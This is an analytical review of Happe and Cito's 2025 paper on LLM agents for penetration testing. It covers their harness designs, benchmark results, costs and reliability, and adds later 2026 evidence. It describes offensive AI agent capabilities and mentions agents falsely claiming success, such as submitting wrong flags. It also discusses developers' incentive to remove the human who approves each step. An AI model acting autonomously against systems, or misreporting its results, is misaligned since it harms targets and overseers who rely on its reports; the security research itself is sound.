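# Happe and Cito's "On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing"

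## What does the paper review, and how far had the field come by mid-2025?

Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, two researchers at TU Wien in Vienna, posted the preprint *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* on 1 July 2025. It is part literature review and part position paper. The review covers two years of attempts to test computer systems by attacking them with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce text, code or commands in reply to a prompt. In the rest, Happe and Cito give their view of why those attempts went as well as they did and what obstacles remain. Few studies exist of how testers work, so they draw on the experience of one of them (the paper does not say which), who had been a professional tester for 13 years. They present their explanation as speculation and ask other researchers to test it.

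Happe and Cito mainly argue that LLMs do well at penetration testing because much of the work is recognising familiar patterns, because the models cope with incomplete and misleading information, and because trained models are cheap to rent. They also argue that poor reliability, safety risks, cost and unsettled questions of responsibility still hold back wider use.

### Penetration testing and the shortage of staff

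In a penetration test, an organisation authorises skilled people to attack its systems so that it can repair the weaknesses before criminals find them. Assignments range from vulnerability scans to red-team exercises. In a vulnerability scan, a tester runs automated software over a few systems and lists what it detects, often without trying to exploit anything. In a red-team exercise, testers pursue a single goal against a whole company without the defenders' knowledge. An internal network test, or assumed-breach simulation, falls between the two. The tester starts inside the company network, as if an intruder had already got past the outer defences, and tries to take over the accounts that administer it. In most companies that means attacking Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions.

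Happe and Cito cover only the daily work of penetration testers, who mostly exploit known vulnerabilities and misconfigurations. They exclude security researchers, who look for previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Happe and Cito begin the argument for automating penetration testing with a staff shortage, citing an estimate by ISC2, a membership organisation for security professionals, that 4.7 million experts are missing. The source, ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), puts the gap at 4,763,963 people (rounded to 4.8 million in ISC2's own announcement, 2024), 19.1% more than in 2023. This figure covers the entire security profession, of which penetration testers are only one part. It is the difference between the staff that organisations say they need and the staff already at work, not a count of vacancies. Respondents named lack of budget as the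 main cause of their shortages, whereas a year earlier it had been a lack of suitable candidates. The figure is therefore better evidence of demand for cheaper security work than of how many testers are missing.

### From language model to agent

An LLM on its own only produces text. To let it act, a programmer connects it to ordinary software called a harness. Together they form an agent, which works in a loop. The harness sends the model its goal and a record of what has happened so far, and the model replies with a command. The harness executes the command on a machine in the test network, adds the output to the record, and sends the updated record to the model, which chooses the next command. A run, meaning one complete attempt at a task, ends when the agent reaches its goal or uses up its allowance of steps.

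Two technical changes made this loop more practical. Tool-calling lets a model request a predefined function in a fixed format, so the harness no longer has to extract a command from prose. Larger context windows let a model take in more text at once. Happe and Cito put the typical window at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens (fragments of words) in 2023 and at 64,000 to 128,000 in 2024. A single network scan can produce pages of output, and the harness has to cut or condense the record once it outgrows the window.

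### How the authors chose their material

For academic research, Happe and Cito searched Google Scholar for surveys on the offensive use of LLMs and found eleven. They took the papers in which an LLM performed penetration testing from these surveys and read them in chronological order to identify what was new in each. For industry, they relied on articles from two security news sites, BleepingComputer and Dark Reading, and on the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish about abuse of their models.

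This is a reasonable way to find the main work in a young field, but it misses some things. Surveys may not include recent or little-noticed papers. News coverage misses a consultancy that quietly uses an LLM in its assignments. Abuse reports cover only what a provider has detected on its own service, so they miss anyone running an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are free to download) on private hardware. The academic history also rests on just twelve papers, and Happe is the lead author of three, including the first and the last, so it is best read as an informed participant's account of the field.

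### From one machine to a network

In 2021, before ChatGPT, Mirsky, Demontis and colleagues combined a literature review with a survey of experts from universities, companies and government in *The Threat of Offensive AI to Organizations*. They identified 33 ways in which AI could help an attacker and judged 24 of them significant threats. They expected AI to matter most in the opening steps of an attack, where the attacker can get what is needed to train and test a model. According to Happe and Cito, they also thought the technology too immature for agents that could attack "without human supervision and aid", and thought software was unlikely to find its own way through an organisation's network soon.

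Two years later, Happe and Cito (2023), in *Getting pwn'd by AI*, connected GPT-3.5 to one deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. The agent started with an ordinary user's account and had to gain full administrative control, which is called privilege escalation. It routinely succeeded, though the machine had several weaknesses it could exploit. Runs differed in the commands the model chose and the weaknesses it found, and the model tended to fixate on one aspect of the system. Results became stable only over longer runs or when Happe and Cito pooled many runs.

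In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a system that proposes each step, which a human then carries out and reports back on. They had found that models handled individual sub-tasks well but lost track of the whole, forgetting earlier discoveries and giving too much weight to whatever had happened last. So they divided the work among three modules. One maintains the overall strategy, another turns the next step into detailed instructions, and a third condenses the tools' output. The strategy module records its progress in a "task tree", in effect a nested to-do list that also holds findings.

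On a benchmark of 13 practice machines, the system completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly. It also solved four of ten current challenges on a commercial training site and came 24th of 248 teams in a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), a contest of hacking puzzles with planted weaknesses and known solutions. A human operator executed the steps, so these results measure the combined performance of human and model and are weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

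A third line of work from 2023 produced the early result easiest to compare with human performance. In *LLMs as Hackers*, Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) built a benchmark of twelve Linux machines, each with exactly one weakness. The benchmark's hints were one-line pointers, mostly to a type of weakness. The revised version of the paper, which a journal accepted in October 2025, reports the following results.

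| Tester | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, reading the raw record of its commands | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, reading its own running summary | 66% | 83% |
| Human professional | 75% | 91% |
| Conventional automated tools | 8–16% | not tested |

The usual comparison, 66% against 75%, is correct but amounts to eight machines against nine. The human score came from a single tester with seven years' experience, who had roughly five minutes per machine and recognised one password from an earlier case. The benchmark therefore does not establish whether the model or the tester was better. The model clearly outperformed conventional tools, but its score depended heavily on the harness, doubling when it worked from a summary of its findings. The summaries helped because GPT-4-Turbo added possible lines of attack to the facts it listed. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained nothing from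 the same technique, and the smallest model in the study solved no machine without hints.

During 2024 researchers widened the range of targets. Fang and colleagues gave agents tool-calling and background documents and had them attack websites. Happe and colleagues report that a GPT-4 agent exploited 42.7% of the vulnerabilities in the test set. In a second experiment, Fang's group gave GPT-4 detailed descriptions of publicly documented vulnerabilities. It exploited 87% of them with the descriptions but only 7% without, so finding a vulnerability was evidently much harder than exploiting it.

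The group's next system had a planning agent that assigned work to specialists in particular kinds of web attack. Happe and Cito write that the planning layer improved results sixfold, and that the specialists and their background documents each doubled them. In the Linux paper, Happe and colleagues give a different estimate for the specialists and documents, based on the original bar charts: removing either one cut success to about a quarter.

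In early 2025, researchers began to target networks. Singer and colleagues tested LLMs on attacks that ran across several machines. They placed a layer of simplified actions between the model and its tools, which allowed even smaller models to succeed. Happe and Cito's *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) introduced Cochise, a prototype that combines the automatic loop from their Linux work with PentestGPT's task tree.

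Cochise has two parts, a planner and an executor. The planner, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o1, maintains the tree. After each task, it receives the executor's summary and the full record of commands and outputs, and updates the tree with anything new. It then selects the next task and provides the context needed for it, such as login details found earlier. The executor, which uses the faster GPT-4o, chooses commands for that task and reads the results. This design addresses the problem Deng and colleagues had described, because the planner keeps track of the overall plan while the executor handles the details.

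The test network was Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a deliberately weak practice network with three domains, which are separately administered groups of accounts and machines. It has five Windows servers and simulated users whose background activity an attacker can exploit. The agent, Cochise, had some help at the start, including a list of likely user names and advice on the quirks of certain tools. Because GOAD is public, Happe and Cito searched the logs for steps that relied on information Cochise had not yet discovered, and found none. That check would catch a memorised password but would be less likely to reveal that a model had learned from published solutions which routes to try first. Cochise took over user accounts on its own, though its results varied from run to run.

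Industry had used AI to find flaws in real software, a result the academic prototypes could not match. Google reported in November 2024 that AI had helped it find 26 vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and in the same month it disclosed that its agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, used OpenAI's o3 to find a zero-day (a vulnerability the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed) in the Linux kernel. But Happe and Cito exclude the search for new vulnerabilities from their definition of penetration testing. In mid-2025, the evidence on penetration testing as they define it still came mainly from laboratories.

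The literature has since grown quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) covers 81 papers, of which two date from 2023, 37 from 2025 and 29 from 2026 up to June. The newest systems it describes learn by trial and error, with an automatic reward for each verified success. Happe and Cito's review does not cover this approach.

### Vibe-hacking and autonomous systems

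Happe and Cito divide how people used LLMs for hacking in 2025 into "vibe-hacking" and autonomous systems. In vibe-hacking, a name they take from "vibe-coding", a person interactively hands hacking tasks to an LLM while staying in charge. The person may ask a chatbot for information or code, work alongside an assistant, or supervise a system like PentestGPT that proposes every step. Autonomous systems such as Cochise receive a goal and pursue it without further instruction.

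Happe and Cito regard vibe-hacking as already established in industry and autonomous hacking as largely a research activity, with the first production systems appearing among both defenders and criminals. Their evidence that vibe-hacking is established is thin. They concede that people seldom discuss it online, and rely instead on anecdotes and on opinions about vibe-coding.

Happe and Cito also expect the boundary between interactive and autonomous systems to fade. As users delegate larger tasks, an interactive session becomes more like an autonomous run, and the two are the same once the instruction is simply to hack a given system. This matters for safety because a person who approves each step can stop a harmful one, and developers of autonomous systems have an incentive to remove that person to improve efficiency.

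## Why would a language model be good at penetration testing?

The early studies used general-purpose models because, as Happe and Cito note, developers rarely released the LLMs they had trained for security work, and the ones they did release lacked features such as tool-calling. Happe and Cito find it surprising that general-purpose models worked for attacking networks. Besides price, they attribute this to the models' pattern-matching and ability to cope with uncertainty.

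### The pattern-matching argument

Happe and Cito spread this argument over several passages. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Much of a tester's daily work consists of recognising weaknesses that testers have met before.
2. Targets resemble one another closely enough for this to work. Over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies, for example, use Active Directory.
3. LLMs are very good at matching patterns.
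4. Their training data contain many worked examples, because testers publish blog posts, incident reports and walkthroughs of CTF puzzles.

If all this is true, LLMs should be well suited to penetration testing. The walkthroughs matter for their form as well as their content, because a typical one goes through an attack step by step, giving the writer's reasoning, the tool and the result, much like the record an agent builds up during a run.

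The main example is a vulnerability assessment. A program on a server often displays its version number or includes it in an error message. The tester compares the version with a catalogue of known vulnerabilities. If one matches, the tester takes an existing exploit (code that uses the vulnerability), fills in the target's details, runs it and compares the output with what a successful attack should produce. Happe and Cito see matching at every stage, from spotting the message and finding the catalogue entry to choosing the settings and judging the result.

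Conventional scanners can already look up version numbers, however, so an LLM has to add value in the later stages, where the exploit must fit a particular target. The evidence there is less favourable. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on the same practice challenges. On tasks that required exploiting a publicly documented vulnerability, about 57% of attempts identified the right one but failed to produce a working exploit. Fang's group had found exploitation the easier part, but they had given GPT-4 a detailed description of each vulnerability. Models can evidently identify a vulnerability by name without recalling enough detail to exploit it.

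### The interviews behind the argument

The claim about testers' work rests mainly on *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), for which Happe and Cito interviewed twelve security professionals. They looked for people with at least four years in the field, approaching security companies, hacking contest finalists and conference participants, and then asked each interviewee to suggest others. All twelve were men, and most worked in or around Central Europe. The interviews averaged 55 minutes and combined prepared topics with open questions. Happe and Cito labelled the transcripts separately before comparing their results, and stopped recruiting when further interviews produced no new themes.

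Several interviewees described something close to pattern-matching. One said, "I search for vulnerabilities that I have seen and exploited before." Others recognised systems from CTFs, or mistakes they had once made as programmers. But the testers also built a mental model of how an application should behave and looked for deviations from it. In web tests they spent most of their time checking whether one user could reach another user's data. These checks depend on the particular application's rules, and the testers did them largely by hand.

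The interviewees called all this intuition, and Happe and Cito only later described it as pattern-matching. That term fits remembering known vulnerabilities better than searching for unexpected behaviour. The argument depends on how much of the work is of each kind, which twelve interviews cannot establish. Happe and Cito also warn that testers may find vulnerabilities where they are used to looking and overlook plenty elsewhere. A model trained on testers' write-ups could learn the same habits.

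The evidence that targets resemble one another is also limited. The Active Directory figure comes from an article that the consultancy Frost & Sullivan published in March 2020, and it covers only very large companies. Companies that use the same product may still make different mistakes when setting it up. Testers' reports of repeatedly finding the same insecure configurations are better evidence. Happe and Cito concede that web applications vary more, although those built on the same framework often share weaknesses.

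### Familiar and unfamiliar targets

When Happe and Cito were writing, researchers disagreed about "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Some argued that these models do not reason as people do and have merely become better at matching patterns. Happe and Cito call this research contested and do not try to settle the dispute. Their argument requires only that LLMs match patterns very well, which they say both sides accept.

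The pattern-matching explanation assumes that the term means roughly the same thing for a tester and a model. A tester who recognises a weakness usually knows why it is one, and can look for the same mistake in a system nobody has written about. A model may be able to do this too, or it may only produce text that resembles its training data. If it only produces such text, it should do well on targets similar to published examples and badly on others.

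Happe and Cito cite one study for the link with training data, *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), which gave a GPT-4o agent 33 vulnerable systems to attack. They report that models could solve a task if people had documented similar ones well in blog posts and walkthroughs. This overstates the result, because Gioacchini and colleagues did not measure how well documented any task was. The agent failed all four cryptography tasks, and they suggested that the model had probably seen fewer examples of such tasks because blogs and forums cover them less fully. In one of the four, however, the agent recovered the secret key but left off its last two characters, so unfamiliarity seems unlikely to explain that failure.

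Other results from the same benchmark suggest the opposite. Eleven of the tasks used publicly known vulnerabilities with published exploits, including Heartbleed and Log4j, two of the most written-about vulnerabilities. The agent solved only one. It located all the targets but identified the vulnerable service in only about half the cases, and even when it had the right exploit, it got the settings wrong 40% of the time. The same model solved eight when a person divided the work into sub-tasks and corrected mistakes, so it had much of the necessary knowledge but could not organise it on its own.

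A comparison from 2026 tests familiarity more directly. ExploitBench measures how well models exploit real vulnerabilities, and OpenAI made a second version using only vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, which a model is much less likely to have seen in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's launch announcement by the IT company noze. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, but the new set may also be harder, and nobody has published a comparison that separates the two effects.

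The older GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell even further, from 78.5% to 11.5%. Astra more than tripled its predecessor's score on the recent vulnerabilities, and better recall of old write-ups would not explain that improvement.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security-testing company Irregular with OpenAI, adds evidence from outside the published record. Each challenge in Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark sets a goal on real, current software or hardware with no planted vulnerability, so some challenges require a new discovery. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34.

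| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, original version | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 vulnerabilities | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigned the tiers by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were rough, since both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The Elite result is clearer, and Irregular concluded from it that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Astra still found several zero-days, including a memory-corruption flaw in a widely used database system that let it run its own code on the server. It found another in a browser's JavaScript engine, in a test where one of the browser's main protections was switched off.

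Others have reported similar successes. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI and software vulnerabilities and found that by October 2025 agents could discover, confirm and repair vulnerabilities in real software without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always unaided. In public records, reports of severe bugs at least a decade old were several times as frequent in 2026 as before.

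Happe and Cito leave the discovery of zero-days out of their definition, but the zero-days show how much their pattern-matching explanation can cover. A model cannot find a zero-day by recalling a published account of it, but it could find one by recognising a familiar type of mistake in unfamiliar code, and memory corruption is a very familiar type. If that also counts as pattern-matching, the explanation still holds, but it then applies to most of what human experts do as well and does little to explain why LLMs in particular succeed. A better test would use equally difficult targets that differed only in how much people had written about them.

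There is also direct evidence that the wrong examples make agents perform worse. Six of the systems that Peng and colleagues tested could search a library of attack knowledge. Three of them scored markedly higher without it, one rising from 42 to 57 points, because the library returned material that did not fit the target and the agent followed it. The two general coding agents, with only simple instructions, beat most of the specialised systems, which supports Happe and Cito's view that ordinary models already know a great deal about hacking.

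### Coping with uncertainty

Testers often cannot tell what an application's response means. Happe and Cito's interviewees described applications that should have refused a request but instead returned data that might or might not belong to the current user. An error message could indicate a vulnerability, a working defence or a harmless fault, and testers chose what to try next based on how they interpreted it.

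Happe and Cito argue that LLMs handle changes in a network well because of how an agent stores information. A rule-based attack program keeps a set of facts about the network, and its programmers must make it delete any that stop being true, for example when a failed attack locks an account or crashes a server. An LLM agent stores its information about the network as a running text record. Happe and Cito believe the model implicitly disregards whatever in that record no longer holds, but they cite no experiment that tests this.

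Happe and Cito don't distinguish between two abilities an agent needs, continuing without full information and giving up beliefs that have become false. An expired password, for example, stays in the text until something removes it, and until then the model may ignore it or use it.

Later research suggests that agents are much worse at giving up false beliefs than Happe and Cito expected. In *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, Markovic (2026) describes a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. The reviewers found that agents often kept working from outdated information, or attached a password or route to the wrong machine. Agents also accepted plausible-looking output as proof that an action had worked. When agents failed to move from one machine to another, the reviewers usually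 traced the failure to an outdated picture of the network, which Happe and Cito had expected LLMs to correct without help.

The reviewers also cite *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark by Ruozhao Yang and colleagues that divides a penetration test into six stages. The nine LLMs tested were generally weak across the stages, and the success rate over the whole sequence was 31%. This figure is less specific than the reviewers' own finding, because a sequence can fail for many reasons besides stale information.

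A different design can avoid much of the trouble. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines and compared their system with the best existing one, using Claude Sonnet 4 in both. Incalmo reached at least one important target in 37 networks, and the other system did so in 3. A network counted as a success if at least one of five attempts worked, but Incalmo succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks.

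The other system used the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chose every command. In the networks that Singer and colleagues analysed closely, between 47% and 90% of the commands were irrelevant to the goal. PentestGPT, which they also tried, often suggested covering its tracks on the attacker's own computer, although this step is normally carried out on the machine that was broken into.

In Incalmo the LLM only plans. It chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. After each task the harness updates a database of what it has learned about the network. The model can query this database, and it can also ask another program which routes to a target look open. Singer and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered:

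- Without the broad tasks, none of ten different models succeeded in any of ten networks.
- Without access to the database and the route-finder, the models succeeded in one to five fewer networks.
- With LLMs carrying out all the tasks in place of the conventional programs, the system failed in all three networks they tried.

Storing an accurate picture of the network outside the model therefore helped, but relieving the model of the detailed work helped more. With Incalmo, an LLM could direct a long attack, but Incalmo took over the job that Happe and Cito thought LLMs did inherently. In the three networks where Incalmo failed, the model still seemed to miss that a scan from inside a network can reveal things that a scan from outside cannot. None of the 40 networks had defenders, who would have made the picture change faster.

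Newer models may need less of this support. Another of Irregular's benchmarks tests whether a model can plan a long attack and recover when a step fails. On it, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average and Sol in 27%.

Misleading evidence is harder to deal with than missing evidence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ATOBench*, had agents based on five models attack a deliberately vulnerable shopping site through a filter that altered some of the site's replies. The site still carried out each request, so the vulnerability was still there even when the filter removed the evidence for it. They compared 225 pairs of runs, each with one altered and one unaltered run, and counted a finding as verified only if the agent obtained real evidence and reported it properly.

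In two of the three tasks, the filter stopped interfering after one or two replies, so an agent could recover by looking again. Verified findings fell from 84% to 58.7% in one of these tasks and from 45.3% to 40% in the other. In the third task, the filter hid the proof from all the usual kinds of request, though a less obvious one would still have revealed it, and verified findings fell from 44% to zero. The agents kept going without working out what was wrong, typically taking 14 more actions than in the unaltered runs, many of them repeats. They tried a different approach in 19 of the 75 altered runs, but none of those attempts recovered the proof. Few real systems mislead so consistently, but defenders could set theirs up to do so.

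### Changing targets and tolerating mistakes

Happe and Cito mention two smaller advantages. LLMs can switch between kinds of target. An agent that finds a web server while testing a company network can start testing the website, while a human team might need a second specialist or another set of tools. Agents can also pick out passwords in ordinary text files. The interviews suggest this is valuable. Testers searched shared folders largely by hand because what counts as useful differs from company to company. But the agent must then remember where each password belongs, and the review of 111 studies found that agents often lose track of this.

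The other advantage is that penetration testing tolerates some hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to make untrue statements. Happe and Cito compare a small amount of it to a tester trying out hypotheses. If a model incorrectly identifies a weakness in a server, the attack fails and the agent moves on, usually with little lost.

This works only while the target's responses can correct the model's guesses. In CTF-style challenges, an agent proves its success by submitting a secret string, and 8 of the 13 specialised systems that Peng and colleagues tested submitted a false one on at least one challenge. Some mistook similar-looking text for the real string. Stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, made the same kind of error. In a real assignment, an agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded may stop before finding the actual weaknesses. Markovic reports that the California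 reviewers therefore advise against letting the model that carries out an action also decide whether the action worked.

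## Is it cheap and reliable enough to use?

Happe and Cito list cost first as a reason LLMs work well for penetration testing and later as an obstacle. The first passage is mainly about building a system, which is cheap because the companies that make the models have already paid to train them. The second is about running it, which can be expensive because the user pays for every token the model reads or writes.

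### Cheap to build, sometimes expensive to run

Happe and Cito see LLMs saving developers work in two ways. General-purpose models already know a good deal about hacking, so developers don't have to collect training data or train a special model, and they can put any missing knowledge into the prompt. LLMs also reduce upkeep. Testers must keep learning new attacks and updating their tools as defenders improve, but part of that work passes to the model's maker, whose next model will have newer material in its training data. The tester still has to wait for that model, and it may behave differently from the old one in other ways.

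The paper puts the cost of running Cochise, Happe and Cito's 2025 prototype, at $0.10 to $11.64. It doesn't give a unit, but the figures are hourly rates. In a 2026 replication report, Happe and Cito put the average cost of a run with o1 and GPT-4o at $23.28. Each run could last two hours, and half of $23.28 is $11.64. Ecosyste.ms' *cochise*, a copy of the project's own description, also lists hourly costs, with about $11 for o1, $2 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and $0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.

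Happe and Cito write that a reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much as an ordinary one in the same prototype, and that spending thousands of dollars in a few hours is "not unheard of". Their results support the first claim, since a run cost about 90 times as much with o1 as with DeepSeek-V3. They give no source for the second, and their most expensive run with o1 cost $35.68. Bills can still jump unexpectedly. In an early test, the agent printed a large file of common passwords, and passing that text to the planner cost $10. Happe and Cito then limited how much output the planner could receive.

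### What the 2025 runs bought

The GOAD study compared five model set-ups, each with six runs of up to two hours. Happe and Cito chose six because they repeated runs until two in a row produced no new accounts or leads, and one set-up needed six runs to reach that point. They counted an account only if the agent had obtained its password or something that worked in its place.

According to a summary of the journal version by Happe and Cito, o1 paired with GPT-4o took over an average of 1.83 accounts per run, compared with 0.83 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.33 for the non-reasoning models. Every run with o1 and GPT-4o took over at least one account, even though 35.9% of the commands were invalid. The agent could often read the error message and correct itself.

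Happe and Cito report an average cost of $17.47 per account for this pair. They calculated a cost per account for each run and averaged the six results, which ranged from $4.65 to $35.68. Dividing the total bill of about $139 by the 11 accounts taken gives $12.63. But some runs took the same accounts, so there were only five different ones, at about $28 each.

They compare this with the $100 to $300 an hour that testing companies charge, and conclude that the LLM is competitive. But the LLM's price is per account, and no human tester attacked the same network, so we don't know how many accounts an hour of human work would have produced. The LLM's price also leaves out the time of anyone who supervises the agent and checks its findings. On the other hand, the average run ended with 6.5 further leads, which a human tester could have followed up.

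### Have prices fallen?

In the 2025 paper, Happe and Cito forecast that prices per token would continue to fall. They cited OpenAI's o1, which cost $60 per million output tokens in January 2025, and the newer o3, which cost $8 five months later. In *Cochise* (2026), they returned to GOAD with two newer models and ran each five times, which offers a way to test the forecast.

| Model | Year | Cost per hour | Accounts per hour |
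|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 2025 | about $2 | 0.4 |
| o1 with GPT-4o | 2025 | $11.64 | 0.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 2026 | $1.75 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | $21.35 | 37.8 |

An hour with the strongest model cost nearly twice as much in 2026 as in 2025, while an hour with the cheaper one cost slightly less. The results improved far more than the prices changed. Both new models took over at least one of GOAD's three domains in every run, and all three in three runs out of five. Gemini-3-Flash did this at about 15% of o1's hourly cost.

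The account totals exaggerate the improvement. Once an attacker controls the server that manages a domain, it can copy the login details of every account stored there, so one success adds many accounts to the total. The 2026 costs of $0.11 per account for Gemini and $0.74 for Opus therefore aren't directly comparable with the earlier $17.47.

The harness had also changed. Both parts of Cochise now record their findings in a shared store, and the planner works from that store and a short summary instead of the raw output. Happe and Cito attribute the offensive ability to the models, but the published comparison has no older model in the new harness, so the effect of the newer models can't be separated from that of the harness. GOAD had also been public for longer, so the newer models may have trained on more write-ups of it.

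Prices for the most capable models have risen instead. According to Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.7 and about twice that of o1 in January 2025. The forecast of falling prices has held for a given level of ability, but a tester who always wants the most capable model may pay more each year. Forrester also expects several agents to use millions of tokens in a thorough scan of one large company's code, which the company might want to repeat weekly.

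### The energy estimate

Happe and Cito also ask whether the benefits of LLM-driven testing justify the energy it uses. They cite the writer Andy Masley, who equated the yearly saving from going vegan with 400,000 ChatGPT queries. Their two best set-ups in the GOAD study averaged 165.75 queries an hour, which they convert to 0.145 million queries a year for an agent running continuously.

The paper's yearly total has a misplaced decimal point. At 165.75 queries an hour, an agent running for all 8,760 hours of a year would make about 1.45 million queries. That is 3.6 times Masley's figure of 400,000, while the paper's total is only roughly a third of it. The agent would pass 400,000 queries after about 100 days.

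Even the corrected total treats an agent's query as equal to a chat query. Judging by the logs, o1 made roughly 300 calls per run, reading about 3,300 tokens and writing about 1,000 in each, including its hidden reasoning, which is much more than a short question and answer. The paper also cites an estimate that some reasoning models use 70 times as much energy as a small model. However, few organisations would run an agent all year, and a two-hour test needs only about 330 queries.

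Happe and Cito suggest that constant testing could prevent "dozens or hundreds" of ransomware incidents and save the resources needed to recover from them. They don't derive that number from their own results or anyone else's, so the cost-benefit comparison has no usable figure for the benefits.

### How many attempts does one success take?

An agent that usually fails may still be useful if someone can afford to run it repeatedly. Happe and Cito's example is Sean Heelan's work with o3 on the Linux kernel. They report that he ran one prompt 100 times and that 8 runs identified a zero-day vulnerability. In his own post, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Heelan gives that figure for a different vulnerability, which he had already found by hand and was using as a test. The same 100 runs also produced 28 false reports. When he gave o3 more code, it found the known vulnerability in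 only 1 of 100 runs, and he noticed the zero-day while reading the reports from those runs.

If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 8%, a 90% chance of success takes 28 runs. At Heelan's false-report rate, those runs would also produce roughly eight false reports, and someone would have to check each one. If *p* is 60%, the rate at which the 2026 version of Cochise took over all of GOAD, three runs are enough for a 90% chance. Three two-hour runs would cost about $10 with Gemini-3-Flash and $128 with Opus 4.7.

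But five runs are too few to establish a 60% success rate. Three successes in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and at 15% the same assurance would take 15 runs.

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gives a firmer estimate because it uses a larger sample, 400 runs against a single unchanging target. Success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a user would need nine runs at the lower rate and two at the higher. The models were already old by the end of 2026. Service outages, which would also have affected a paying customer, cut short 39 of the runs with Claude, so its success rate partly reflects the reliability of the provider's service.

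Long attacks are harder to complete reliably. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network built to measure how far an attacker gets, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to do so. At that rate, it would need seven attempts for a 90% chance of completing the attack at least once. The range had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alerts.

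In Heelan's later work, *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), two agents wrote exploits for a zero-day in a JavaScript engine, with no published exploit to copy. They solved most of his challenges in less than an hour and fairly cheaply. The 8% is now a poor guide to current models, though this result doesn't replace it, because writing an exploit for a known flaw is a different task from finding the flaw.

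### When repetition doesn't help

The formula assumes that every run starts fresh. Happe and Cito advise rebuilding GOAD after each run because the agent's actions damage it. A client's network can't be reset this way, so the damage from one run changes the conditions for the next and may disrupt the client's work.

Repetition also undermines a test that is supposed to go unnoticed. If defenders had a 10% chance of detecting any one run, they would have a 95% chance of detecting at least one of 28 runs.

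The runs are also not really independent, since a model tends to make the same choices in each. In the 2025 study, the planner listed several advanced attacks as options but never chose them. More runs would help only if the model sometimes chose differently. In *How We Got Here?* (2026), a post for the Austrian funding programme netidee, Happe still regarded consistency as one of the main unsolved problems. He wrote that an agent which succeeds one time in ten is of little use to a professional.

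The 2025 paper describes two kinds of remedy. One improves a single agent, for example by having it question its own conclusions, keep better records or correct failed commands. The other combines several agents and uses another LLM to judge their results. Happe and Cito cite Anthropic's experience that a multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens as a similar single agent. For the same money, a user could run the single agent almost four times. If each run succeeds 8% of the time, the multi-agent system would have to succeed more than about 27% of the time to be better value. Better design may help more than adding agents or repeating runs, as Incalmo's consistent results suggest.

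### Small changes and the limits of benchmarks

An agent's results can also change while the target stays the same. Happe and Cito warn that slightly rewording the prompt, or using a new version of the same model, can change what the agent does. They cite *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, in which Jia He and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. GPT-3.5-turbo's performance varied by up to 40% on a code translation task. Larger models were more stable, and the task was not penetration testing, so this is weak evidence of how much a 2026 agent's results would vary in a penetration test.

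Happe and Cito saw a similar effect in their own work when a model grading other models' answers changed its verdicts after they asked for its output in a fixed format. Settings that should make a model repeat itself exactly don't always work. A small correction to a prompt halfway through an experiment can therefore spoil a researcher's comparison, and a company's successful trial may not predict how the agent will behave after the provider updates the model.

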